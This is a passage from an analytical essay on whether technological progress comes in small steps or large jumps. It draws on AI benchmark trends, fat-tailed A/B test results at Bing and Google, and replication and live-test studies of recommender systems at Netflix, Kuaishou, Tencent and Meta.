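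In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons using more tasks. It estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just over three and a half hours for GPT-5 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The doubling time estimated in January depends on the start date chosen for the trend.

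| Models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | × 3.6 |
| 2023 | 131 days | × 6.9 |
| 2024 | 89 days | × 17 |

Estimates from later in 2026 showed slower growth than the one in the table's bottom row. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, was doubling every 4.2 months, or growing about sevenfold a year. Progress has sped up since 2019 by any of these figures, but the fastest estimate covers the shortest period.

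Since then, models have become too capable for the task set to measure them well. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report. When a model succeeds on nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most of the tasks tested. A few more failures on the longest tasks can then change the estimate by many hours, and METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable.

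METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it lacks the capacity to test every release. In November 2026, the public-education site Globaia still listed April's figure of roughly 17 hours as the longest time horizon. The lack of growth since April reflects a shortage of long tasks and is not evidence that capability stalled.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

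Under the ECI formula, a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. The score increases slowly while the test is far too hard, quickly when capability is close to the test's difficulty, and slowly again near the maximum. The table shows the expected scores on two equally difficult tests if capability rises by exactly 7 points every six months. One test has the slope Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles (0.21), and the other has the slope it gives for WeirdML (0.08).

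| Month | Capability minus difficulty | Score at slope 0.21 | Score at slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −21 | 1% | 16% |
| 6 | −14 | 5% | 25% |
| 12 | −7 | 19% | 36% |
| 18 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 7 | 81% | 64% |
| 30 | 14 | 95% | 75% |
| 36 | 21 | 99% | 84% |

The score on the steep test rises four percentage points in the first six months and 31 between months 12 and 18, although capability improves by the same amount in both periods. Someone who looked only at months 12 and 24 would see a leap from 19% to 81% on the steep test, but ordinary progress on the shallow one.

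The older dispute over "emergent" abilities raised a similar problem, but it compared models by size or computing power, not by date.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the ARC-AGI series, gives models unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

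An S-curve alone does not explain that rise well. Opus 4.6 and Astra are 12 ECI points apart. On a curve as steep as the one for the original ARC-AGI, 12 points would have lifted the score from 0.5% to about 6%. Reaching 62.7% would take a slope of nearly 0.5, more than twice as steep. ARC-AGI-3 may be that steep, or models may have improved faster at what it tests than they did in general. Scores this close to zero are also an unreliable baseline, because a few extra successes can double them.

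OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9%, using a different harness, the software that shows the model each puzzle and carries out its moves. This harness had features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context. The 62.7% score came from the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare developers. The two harnesses gave scores 37 points apart for the same model on the same day. Comparing the 99.9% with the March score would therefore count the effect of changing the software as progress made over six months.

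FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, gives a different result. On Tier 4, its hardest part, the best model scored about 5% at launch in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the set with a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the launch score is not comparable with current ones. The table uses scores on the corrected version from Epoch AI, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and OpenAI. The last column comes from a single S-curve fitted to the five results, with a difficulty of 155.3 and a slope of 0.305.

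| Model | Release | ECI | Tier 4 score | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 75% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 98% | 97% |

The FrontierMath score rose from 20% to 98% in eleven months, and a single curve that assumes steadily rising capability fits the whole rise to within three percentage points. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because FrontierMath is one of the tests used to calculate the ECI. Claude Opus 4.5 also falls well below the curve, scoring 5% when its ECI of 150.0 implies about 16%. Still, the series can be explained without a sudden jump in capability. The best score on Tier 4 is now 100%, so that tier cannot measure further progress.

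### Jumps in other technologies

These steps can be compared with the jumps AI Impacts found when it examined a few dozen trends in the history of technology. Ten events each produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the steamship *Great Eastern* (ship size), the George Washington Bridge (span length), the first nuclear weapons (explosive power per unit of weight) and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

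Such a search cannot show how often technologies jump in general, but it does show that some jumps equal a century of earlier progress. The o1-mini jump equalled only two years. But measuring jumps in years of progress sets a high bar for AI. At 3 points a year, a ten-year jump on the ECI would be 30 points in one release, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro. At 14 points a year, it would be 140 points, more than three times the total gain since GPT-4.

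### Small gains or a few large ideas

An index can rise smoothly even if some of the ideas behind it were major advances. Developers improve models partly by using more computing power and partly through algorithmic progress, which means getting the same performance with less computing power. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the computing power needed by a factor of almost three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, derived its own estimate from benchmark scores and reported that it was consistent with earlier work.

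Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied a roughly 22,000-fold improvement over those 11 years. When they removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time, and added estimates from other studies for the rest, they could account for less than a factor of 100. They found most of the missing improvement by comparing models of different sizes. The transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, has a greater advantage over its predecessor in larger models. With that effect included, they could explain a factor of nearly 7,000, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

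If they are right, one large idea accounts for much of the progress, but its benefits arrived over years, as developers built bigger models. That would be evidence against Christiano's guess that big jumps make up only about a tenth of algorithmic progress, though it fits his expectation that performance rises fairly smoothly. Both studies mainly concern how efficiently developers train a model to predict text, so they leave out much of what reasoning models have added since 2024.

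### From test scores to useful work

Most jobs demand a success rate well above 50%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be nearer a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be about one seventieth. Under that assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes or less. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, while METR's table from the previous month listed a best 50% horizon of more than five hours.

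Some scores also overstate capability. Margondai and colleagues report evidence that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. Given only a description of the fault, models found the right file far more often in the projects the test uses than in others. Time limits also affect how agents compare with people. In an older comparison that the paper cites, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high with 32 hours.

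Tests built from paid work come closer to measuring usefulness. The Remote Labor Index tests models on projects of the kind clients pay freelancers to do. In its *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement, Anthropic reported that the model scored 41.3%, about twice the next-best score in its table, although Anthropic was reporting on its own product. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

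## Controlled experiments at search engines

Search engines can measure usefulness more directly than a benchmark can, because they test each change on their users. Their experiments are among the most detailed records of incremental progress, with thousands of results, most of them very small.

### From proposal to launch at Google

Suppose an engineer at Google has an idea for ranking pages better when people search for medicines. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes the stages the change would go through. First, people outside the company, known as Search Quality Raters, assess how well pages answer a search. They also use Google's published guidelines to judge how expert, authoritative and trustworthy the content is. Their ratings help Google check the quality of its results but do not directly affect where a page ranks.

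Raters also compare two sets of results side by side, one with the change and one without, and say which they prefer and why.

If the change looks promising, Google tests it on real users, usually starting with 0.1% of them, and compares their behavior with that of a control group. Analysts look at what people click on, how many searches they make, how often they abandon a search and how long they take to click on a result. These signals can be ambiguous, since someone who clicks on nothing may have given up or may have found the answer on the results page.

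Small effects also require very large trials. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a standard rule for the number of users each version needs:

*n* ≈ 16*σ*²/*δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measure across users, and *δ* is the smallest difference the test should reliably detect. In the paper's example, 7.19% of users click. Detecting a 2% relative improvement in that rate takes about 516,000 users per version. Detecting a 0.1% improvement, which is 20 times smaller, would take 400 times as many, or about 207 million.

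Finally, experienced engineers and data scientists review the results, along with legal and privacy experts. Google says it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people. In July 2026, the latest counts on its page were still from 2023.

| Stage | Number in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Search quality tests | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments | 124,942 |
| Live experiments | 16,871 |
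| Launches | 4,781 |

Google ran about 3.5 live experiments for every launch. Engineers may test several versions of one idea, or the same version more than once, so the share of ideas that succeed is not necessarily two in seven.

### Why launch counts do not measure improvement

Google counted 1,653 launches in 2016 and 3,234 in 2018, and the annual total nearly tripled between 2016 and 2023. This doesn't mean search was improving three times as fast, because a launch count gives the same weight to a new ranking method as to a fix for a few rare searches. The count also rises if engineers split one project into five launches. Some launches may only stop results from getting worse, for example when spammers find a way around the existing rules.

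Adding up the measured gains from launched changes tends to overstate the total improvement. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, describes a conversation its author says he has encountered in some form at every company with a testing team. The team reports that it ran 100 experiments, launched 23 changes and raised the share of visitors who buy something by 28%. An executive replies that the share is slightly lower than last year. Market conditions may explain part of the gap, but luck probably does too. Each measured effect is the true effect plus random error, so a team that launches the changes with the best results will tend to pick ones whose errors made them look better than they were.

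Measuring progress therefore requires estimating how large the true effects are. Google's page gives no estimate, but researchers have published some for Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

### The Bing study

By 2013, Bing was running more than 250 experiments on a typical day (Bing, 2013). Almost every user was in about 15 of them at once, so there were some 30 billion possible combinations of versions.

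Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analysed tests from Microsoft's experimentation platform. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft. The study's main measure was the success rate, the share of a user's searches in which they found what they were looking for. Microsoft estimates this rate from detailed records of behavior, using a private formula. The study expresses effects relative to the control group, so a gain of 0.1% would raise a success rate of 80% to 80.08%.

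The researchers kept only tests that changed the user's experience, such as ranking or page design, and only English-speaking users in the United States. They dropped tests that affected a small set of searches, such as those about basketball, and tests that compared several versions of an idea. They also dropped tests with fewer than a million users, tests shorter than a week or longer than four weeks, and tests with signs of faulty data. This left 1,505 experiments, or 1,466 after they removed those with engineering or design problems.

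| Measured effect on success rate | 2018 draft |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001% |
| Standard deviation | 0.063% |
| Width of the middle half of results | 0.036% |
| Lowest | −0.220% |
| Highest | 1.525% |
| Average standard error | 0.029% |

The average experiment had about 19 million users and lasted 11 days. Even so, the typical standard error was nearly as large as the range spanned by the middle half of the results. The best result was 24 standard deviations above the mean, which would practically never happen if the effects followed a bell curve.

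The draft was marked preliminary, and the data changed later. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) give a mean of −0.0012%, and their other figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.029%, less than half the draft's. In a sample of 1,466 experiments, the draft's maximum of 1.525% would alone produce a standard deviation of 0.04%, so the later analysis probably excluded that result or covered many more experiments. Kohavi and colleagues read a chart in the journal version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), as showing that effects rarely exceed 0.3%. The draft's maximum is therefore doubtful evidence of how large the best ideas were.

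### Most of the gain from a few ideas

A distribution is fat-tailed if rare extreme values account for much of the total. The Bing study represents the true effect of an idea, *δ*, as

*δ* = *M* + *s* · *t*_*α*

where *M* is the center of the distribution, *s* sets its scale, and *t*_*α* is a random number from Student's *t*-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails. Far from the center, the chance of an effect larger than *x* shrinks in proportion to *x*^(−*α*), so a smaller *α* means fatter tails. The researchers add random error of the known size and find the values of *M*, *s* and *α* that best explain the measured results.

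They estimated *α* at 1.15 in the draft and 1.31 in the 2019 paper. At 1.31, effects ten times as large are only about 20 times as rare. On an ordinary bell curve, going from two to four standard deviations above the mean makes an effect about 700 times as rare.

According to the newsletter, a later draft of the study found that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. That figure is second-hand, but it agrees with the fitted model. If Bing knew every idea's true effect and launched only the good ones, the best 2% (about 29 ideas in a sample of 1,466) would produce about three quarters of the gain under the 2018 estimates and just under 60% under the 2019 estimates.

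A team that launched fifteen changes that each improved its measure by 0.1%, and one that improved it by 1.5%, would gain 3% in total, half of it from the one large change.

This pattern seems to contradict Hanson's claim that most of the value of innovation lies in many small advances. But progress at Bing could depend on a few ideas and still look fairly smooth from year to year, because even the largest gains were small compared with a year's progress. Bing's engineers proposed about a thousand ideas a year, and the draft estimates that tests of the usual size yielded an average gain of 0.0046% per idea tested. A thousand such tests would raise the success rate by 4.6%. At that pace, the 1.525% result would equal about four months of progress, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump.

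Airbnb's search team improved at a similar rate on a different measure. According to Kohavi and colleagues, 250 experiments over a year and a half raised conversion, the share of visitors who book, by 6% in total. The average successful experiment added 0.3%, which implies about 20 successes.

### Why more tests could mean faster progress

Fat tails also affect how a company should divide its users among experiments. If it launches only changes whose measured gain is at least five standard errors, it will catch almost every idea whose true gain is above seven standard errors. Azevedo and colleagues show that, for small tests, the expected value found this way grows with the number of users *n* as *n*^((*α* − 1)/2).

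With *α* at 1.15, a test with a twentieth of the users should find about 80% as much value. In the draft's full model, a test with one million users similarly captures 75% of the value of one with 20 million. With *α* at 4, the smaller test would find only about 1% as much. Small tests are therefore worthwhile if most of the value lies in a few large successes, which are easy to detect.

The draft estimates that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would increase Bing's gains by 18.5%, while the version quoted in the newsletter gives 17%. Both estimates assume that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), which uses data from Netflix, notes that the average quality of ideas may fall as a company tests more of them. But Bing's screening may not have been picking the best ideas. In one area, about 20%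 of developed ideas failed tests with human raters and never reached users, and the draft's preliminary analysis found that those tests predicted live results poorly.

### How far to believe a measured gain

A measured gain of 0.05% at Bing could be a real improvement of that size, or a worthless change plus chance error. Chance is the more likely explanation because most ideas have almost no effect. The best estimate is therefore much closer to zero than the measurement, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. A measured gain of 0.3% needs almost no correction, because real effects of that size do occur, while a worthless change would need a chance error of more than 13 standard errors to produce it.

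Azevedo and colleagues turn this into a rule that a company should launch a change if the best estimate of its true gain exceeds the cost of putting it into the product, with both expressed in the same units. In a typical Bing test, which they take to have a standard error of 0.0224%, a change that costs nothing needs a measured gain of 0.47 standard errors. The threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors if the change costs the equivalent of a 0.01% gain, and to 3.61 if it costs the equivalent of a 0.05% gain.

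These thresholds also show how much to shrink a result, because the best estimate equals the cost at each one. The first three fat-tailed estimates in the table come from the thresholds, and the other estimates follow from the distributions in the 2019 paper.

| Measured gain | In standard errors | Best estimate, fat tails | Best estimate, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0% | 0.003% |
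| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.300% | 13.4 | 0.296% | 0.119% |

Modeling the Bing effects with a bell curve of the same average and spread would shrink every measured result by about 60%, which would overstate small gains and remove most of a large one. Under the fat-tailed model, when a measured gain barely passes the usual 5% significance test (1.96 standard errors, or 0.044%), the best estimate of the true gain is below 0.01%. A company that added up many such gains at their measured values would greatly overstate its progress.

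*Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (Pananos, 2026) reports a similar problem at Datadog, whose platform analyses A/B tests. The platform's default method assumes that true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. Under that assumption, only about one experiment in 16,000 has a true effect above 20% in either direction. Pananos sees effects around that size more often than expected, and some are measured too precisely for random error to explain them fully. He proposes using a mixture of several bell curves instead, which also shrinks small results heavily and large ones lightly.

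In shrinkage, a result counts as "large" only if it is many times its standard error. Kohavi and colleagues re-examined a published test in which rounding the corners of web elements raised clicks by 55%. The test had 919 visits, so the result was only about two standard errors from zero. Their three replications, each with more than 1.9 million users, found gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

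Software bugs are another reason to doubt an extreme result. Dmitriev (2016), in slides about experiments at Microsoft, cites Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. The shrinkage formula accounts for random error but not for bugs, and a few undetected bugs could make a distribution look fat-tailed when it is not. The Bing researchers removed suspicious experiments for this reason. Their 2019 paper cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay, which makes it less likely that bugs at Bing explain the whole pattern.

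### The advertisement headline

The best-known large gain at Bing came from a small change. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by joining each title to the line of text below it. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on online experiments, managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before a developer tried it because it was easy to program. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) report in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* that the change raised Bing's revenue by about 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

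The effort behind a change and expert opinion are therefore both poor guides to its effect. The change to Bing's ad headlines required no advance in AI. It made Bing much more profitable without improving its ranking system, and higher advertising revenue is not evidence that people found what they wanted more often.

The chapter calls it the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history, so it is an extreme case. Kohavi estimates in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that perhaps one in 500 Bing experiments produces a breakthrough. Dmitriev reports that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm, and that the success rate was lower at Bing.

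### Limits of the Bing evidence

Bing was a mature product, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to newer or smaller ones. They mention anecdotal evidence that other Microsoft products with less A/B testing experience had a larger share of statistically significant results. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* cites industry wisdom that most ideas have little effect on an optimised product, while many produce big wins on a relatively unoptimised one. The small steps at Bing may therefore reflect the product's maturity more than the pace of the underlying technology.

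The evidence for fat tails also comes from short-run measures, which record behavior during a test lasting a few weeks. A change that helped people find things faster in its first two weeks may not have helped keep them using Bing a year later. The draft includes two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers considered more important but found very hard to change. The measured effects on both varied about as much as they would from random error alone. The estimated *α* was about 4 on each, which means much thinner tails, but results this noisy reveal little about the true effects.

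The researchers also dropped tests longer than four weeks, partly because engineers often expected more from those ideas, so the sample excluded some of the experiments most likely to involve major changes. No experiment in the study replaced the search engine with a different kind of product, such as one that answers questions with a language model. An A/B test could compare the two kinds of product, but a few weeks might be too short for people to learn new habits. Bing's record therefore shows how quickly engineers improved an existing design, but it is little help in predicting how much a new design would add.

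## Replication studies and live tests of recommender systems

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Contestants then predicted other ratings, which Netflix had kept secret, and Netflix scored them by

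√(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²).

Cinematch's error was 0.9525 stars, so the target was 0.8572. The contest took almost three years.

| Year | Best reduction in error |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 8.43% |
| 2008 | 9.44% |
| 2009 | 10.06% |

The team leading the Netflix Prize in 2007, a group of AT&T researchers, blended 107 methods. The 2009 winners, a merger of three teams, blended hundreds. Their final error of 0.8567 was less than a tenth of a star lower than that of Cinematch, Netflix's own system.

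Netflix put only two of the methods into use. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico of Netflix explained why on the company's technology blog in 2012. One method, matrix factorisation, describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The other was a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Together the two methods had an error of 0.88, roughly 7.5% below Cinematch's, which was about three quarters of the improvement the winners achieved with hundreds of methods.

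Even those two took work, because Netflix had more than five billion ratings by then and customers kept adding more. Its engineers tried some of the later methods on recorded data and decided the extra accuracy did not justify the effort of building them into the product. Netflix was also moving from DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people played and whether they finished it, so predicting star ratings mattered less.

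### Gains over weak baselines

The Netflix Prize at least gave every team the same target and the same hidden ratings. In most published research, the researchers themselves choose and run the baseline, which is the existing method that a new one has to beat.

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong and colleagues examined whether reported improvements in document search had added up over time. They collected results from papers published at one leading conference from 1998 to 2008 and at another from 2004 to 2008. The papers used the same public test collections, so scores from different years were comparable. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant, but the researchers found little evidence that search had improved over the decade. Many baselines scored below the median of the systems that had originally competed on those collections, and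 only a handful of new methods beat the best original system.

Suppose ten papers in a row each report a 5% gain. If each starts from the previous paper's result, the total gain is 63%. If all ten start from the same old baseline, the total may be only 5%, and nobody reading the papers one at a time would notice.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce the results of 18 neural-network recommendation methods from recent papers at major conferences. With reasonable effort, they could reproduce seven. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending items liked by people with similar tastes, often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. The group extended the study in 2021 and found that simpler methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural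 methods it reproduced.

Tuning explains much of this. Most methods have settings that affect their accuracy, and researchers have more reason to search for good settings for their own method than for the ones they compare it with. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), Rendle, Zhang and Koren carefully set up ordinary matrix factorisation on a widely used set of film ratings, and it beat the published results of every newer method. Koren had been on the team that won the Netflix Prize, and the paper describes how much work the contestants needed to get good results from simple methods.

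Neural search systems built on Google's language model BERT did produce clear gains over strong baselines, and in late 2019 Jimmy Lin, a search researcher who had criticised the "neural hype", published a recantation. Together, the replication studies and the BERT results show that a field can report many gains while making very little progress, and then make a real advance soon afterwards.

Some published recommenders are still weakly tuned. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested changes to HSTU, a recommender from Meta that held the best result on a public film dataset. The unmodified model had the right film among its top ten guesses 35.67% of the time. Adding information about the time between a user's actions raised that to 36.03%, and dropout, a standard technique that randomly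 switches off parts of a network during training, raised it to 35.90%. A rival model could therefore have narrowly beaten the published HSTU result without a better design.

### Predicting the next action

HSTU belongs to a newer family of models called generative recommenders. Older ranking models score each candidate item from many separate facts about the user and the item, and engineers design much of this input, such as counts of past clicks, by hand. A generative recommender treats all of the user's past actions as a sequence and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text.

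*GEMs* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The system represents each video by three codes, each chosen from a list of 8,192. The model uses a user's history to generate the codes for the next video one at a time, keeping the most promising combinations at each step. Three codes allow about 550 billion combinations, more than enough for the roughly 100 million videos in the data.

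Some recommender systems described as generative still score items one by one. *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, makes this distinction for its own models. Tencent's CCFormer reads sequences and uses the transformer design of language models, but it scores each candidate, so engineers can replace an older ranking model with it without changing the rest of the pipeline. Kuaishou's OneRec goes further by replacing both the search for candidates and their ranking with one model that generates recommendations directly.

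### Scaling laws for recommenders

The main argument for generative recommenders is that they keep improving as developers add data and computing power. Zhai and colleagues, who introduced HSTU in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), reported that its quality followed a scaling law over a thousandfold range of training computation. *TGR* cites a 12.4% gain in Meta's live tests of HSTU, far larger than the usual result at a search engine. That gain was in the main type of engagement Meta measured, while a separate measure of consumption rose 4.4%.

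Chen and colleagues express the law for a model with *N* adjustable numbers, trained on *D* examples, as

loss = *a* · *N*^*b* · *D*^*c*

where the loss is the model's prediction error on data it has not seen, and *b* and *c* are negative if more of each helps. Suppose *b* is −0.05. A model ten times as large then has an 11% lower loss, and making it ten times larger again removes 11% of what remains. A scaling law of this kind promises steady progress, but each equal step costs ten times as much as the one before.

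According to *TGR*, older ranking models have no such law, and their quality levels off as developers add parameters. Chen and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that. One of their three model families, Wukong, estimates the chance of a click in the traditional way, from combinations of features, and its loss followed a power law about as closely as HSTU's did. They trained it on advertising datasets that spanned a tenfold range in size, up to 4.2 billion examples. The ability to scale therefore does not seem to depend on predicting a sequence. Wukong may still level off beyond that range, though, and because it was a recent design, older ones may well have stopped improving sooner.

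The same researchers changed the models in more than 40 ways, for example by altering the training method, adding layers or removing data. Almost every altered model still followed a power law, with its own values of *a*, *b* and *c*. This suggests that engineers can screen ideas with less compute by training the altered model at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale, fitting the curve and predicting the loss at 100%. If the model and data shrink together, the five runs use 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 55% of the compute of one full run. In their trials, engineers would keep an idea if it had more than a 90% chance of lowering the full-scale loss by at least 1%.

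A single small trial can be misleading. When the researchers added film genres to the text given to Llama, Meta's open language model, its recommendations became worse at small scale but better at full scale. The same addition made the recommendations of Qwen, Alibaba's language model, worse at full scale. Results from the smallest version of Qwen also stopped following the power law, perhaps because the model was too small to use the longer text. A company that rejects ideas after one small test will discard some good ones, which is another reason a record of launched changes is a poor guide to how many good ideas were available.

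All of these experiments used recorded public data. They show that engineers can predict a model's error, but not how users will respond to its recommendations.

### The seven-day test at Kuaishou

Zhou and colleagues tested GEMs on both. Most generative recommenders read fewer than 10,000 of a user's past actions, because longer histories take too much computing time, and on a busy short-video app 10,000 actions may cover only a few months. The average Kuaishou user in their data had 14,500 recorded actions and the most active had 100,000. GEMs divides the history into the latest 256 actions, the rest of the latest 5,000, and everything older. It processes the recent part in full, selects the most relevant actions from the middle part, and uses a precomputed summary of the oldest part.

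The researchers served 5% of users with GEMs and another 5% with a generative model that used only the latest 256 actions. The test ran for seven days on Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite, a separate version of the app. The brackets give the confidence intervals.

| Measure | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in the app | +0.13% (0.07% to 0.19%) | +0.17% (0.06% to 0.27%) |
| Time in the app per user | +0.11% (0.05% to 0.17%) | +0.14% (0.07% to 0.25%) |
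| Total video watch time | +0.20% | +0.35% |
| Watch time per video view | +0.42% | +0.26% |

For someone who spends two hours a day on Kuaishou, a 0.11% increase is about eight seconds a day. The effect is small but well above zero. On the main app, watch time per view rose more than total watch time, which implies that people watched about 0.2% fewer videos but spent longer on each. On Lite, they watched slightly more videos and also spent longer on each.

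The test measures the value of a longer history within a generative model and does not compare generative recommenders with older ones. The control was also fairly weak, since the paper lists rival systems that read thousands of actions, including HSTU with 8,000. Extending the history from 256 actions to a few thousand might have produced part of the gain without the rest of the design.

GEMs looked much better on recorded data. The correct three-code combination was among the model's 1,000 best candidates 27% of the time with only the recent actions and 38% of the time with the full history, a relative improvement of more than 40%. Several things can explain why the gain in the app was so much smaller. The offline test counts only the video the person watched next, although they might have enjoyed hundreds of others just as much. Other parts of the system also influence what appears on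 the screen, and people have limited time for videos, however good the selection.

Tencent's results show the same gap.

| System | Gain on recorded data | Gain in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| GEMs (Kuaishou) | 10% to 21% in recall over the best rival | 0.13% to 0.17% in total app time |
| BARGE (Tencent) | 10.2% to 16.9% in correct top-five guesses | 0.60% in click rate, 1.70% in reading time |
| HiGR (Tencent) | 15.9% to 21.3% in the quality of whole lists | up to 1.22% in average watch time |
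| TGR-Reason (Tencent) | 477.8% in correct first guesses for new users | 1.75% in "effective consumption rate" |

The two columns have different baselines and measures, so their ratio can't reliably be used to convert one into the other. TGR-Reason's 477.8% probably reflects a very low starting point, and the live figure beside it is not limited to new users. Among new users alone, about whom the older system had the least information, the share who took a desired action after seeing a recommendation rose 13.09%, the largest live gain in the report.

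Small offline gains can also matter. Chen and colleagues, citing the HSTU paper, write that reducing a recommender's loss by 0.1% typically raises a company's main measures by more than 0.5%. A percentage change in one offline measure is therefore a poor guide to product quality unless the company has checked how that measure relates to live results.

The offline part of the GEMs study has the weak-baseline problem too. The strongest rival by one measure, TIGER, took at most 1,024 actions as input. Increasing its history from 256 to 1,024 actions had raised its score by 26%, more than GEMs' 21% lead over it. A longer history might have closed some of that gap, although it would have required more computation. Outsiders cannot check this because the experiment used Kuaishou's private logs. The researchers reasonably argue that public datasets are far too small for the question. In one they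 cite, the average user has about eight recorded actions.

### A year's growth and a single release at Meta

Meta reports much larger numbers to its investors. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) said better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, its text-based network, by 10%. Time spent watching video on Instagram had risen more than 30% in a year.

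In mid-2026 Meta reported that its largest ranking release to date for Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. It would take 33 gains of that size, compounded, to reach 5%, and 175 to reach 30%. Sessions and viewing time are different measures, so these numbers only give a sense of scale. Still, Meta's individual improvements seem to be about as small as Kuaishou's.

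Many small releases could add up to a large annual gain, especially if, as at Bing, a few of them contribute most of it. But the annual figures also reflect many things other than ranking. According to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, the number of people who used at least one of Meta's apps each day rose 8% over the same year. More users mean more total viewing time even if nobody's habits change. Creators may also have posted more videos, and some of the extra video time may have replaced time people had spent looking at photos. Unlike an A/B test, a comparison with last year has no control group to separate out these influences.

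The results Meta reported for the third quarter of 2026 are mostly about advertising. According to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, Meta said that its advertising models and AI-based understanding of users had helped increase clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3% and conversions, the purchases or other actions that advertisers want, by 15.7%. Other causes may also have contributed. An early Instagram trial that used language models to help infer people's preferences raised one type of conversion by 1%, so the gain from a single project was again much smaller than the aggregate.

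| Change on a year earlier | Third quarter of 2026 |
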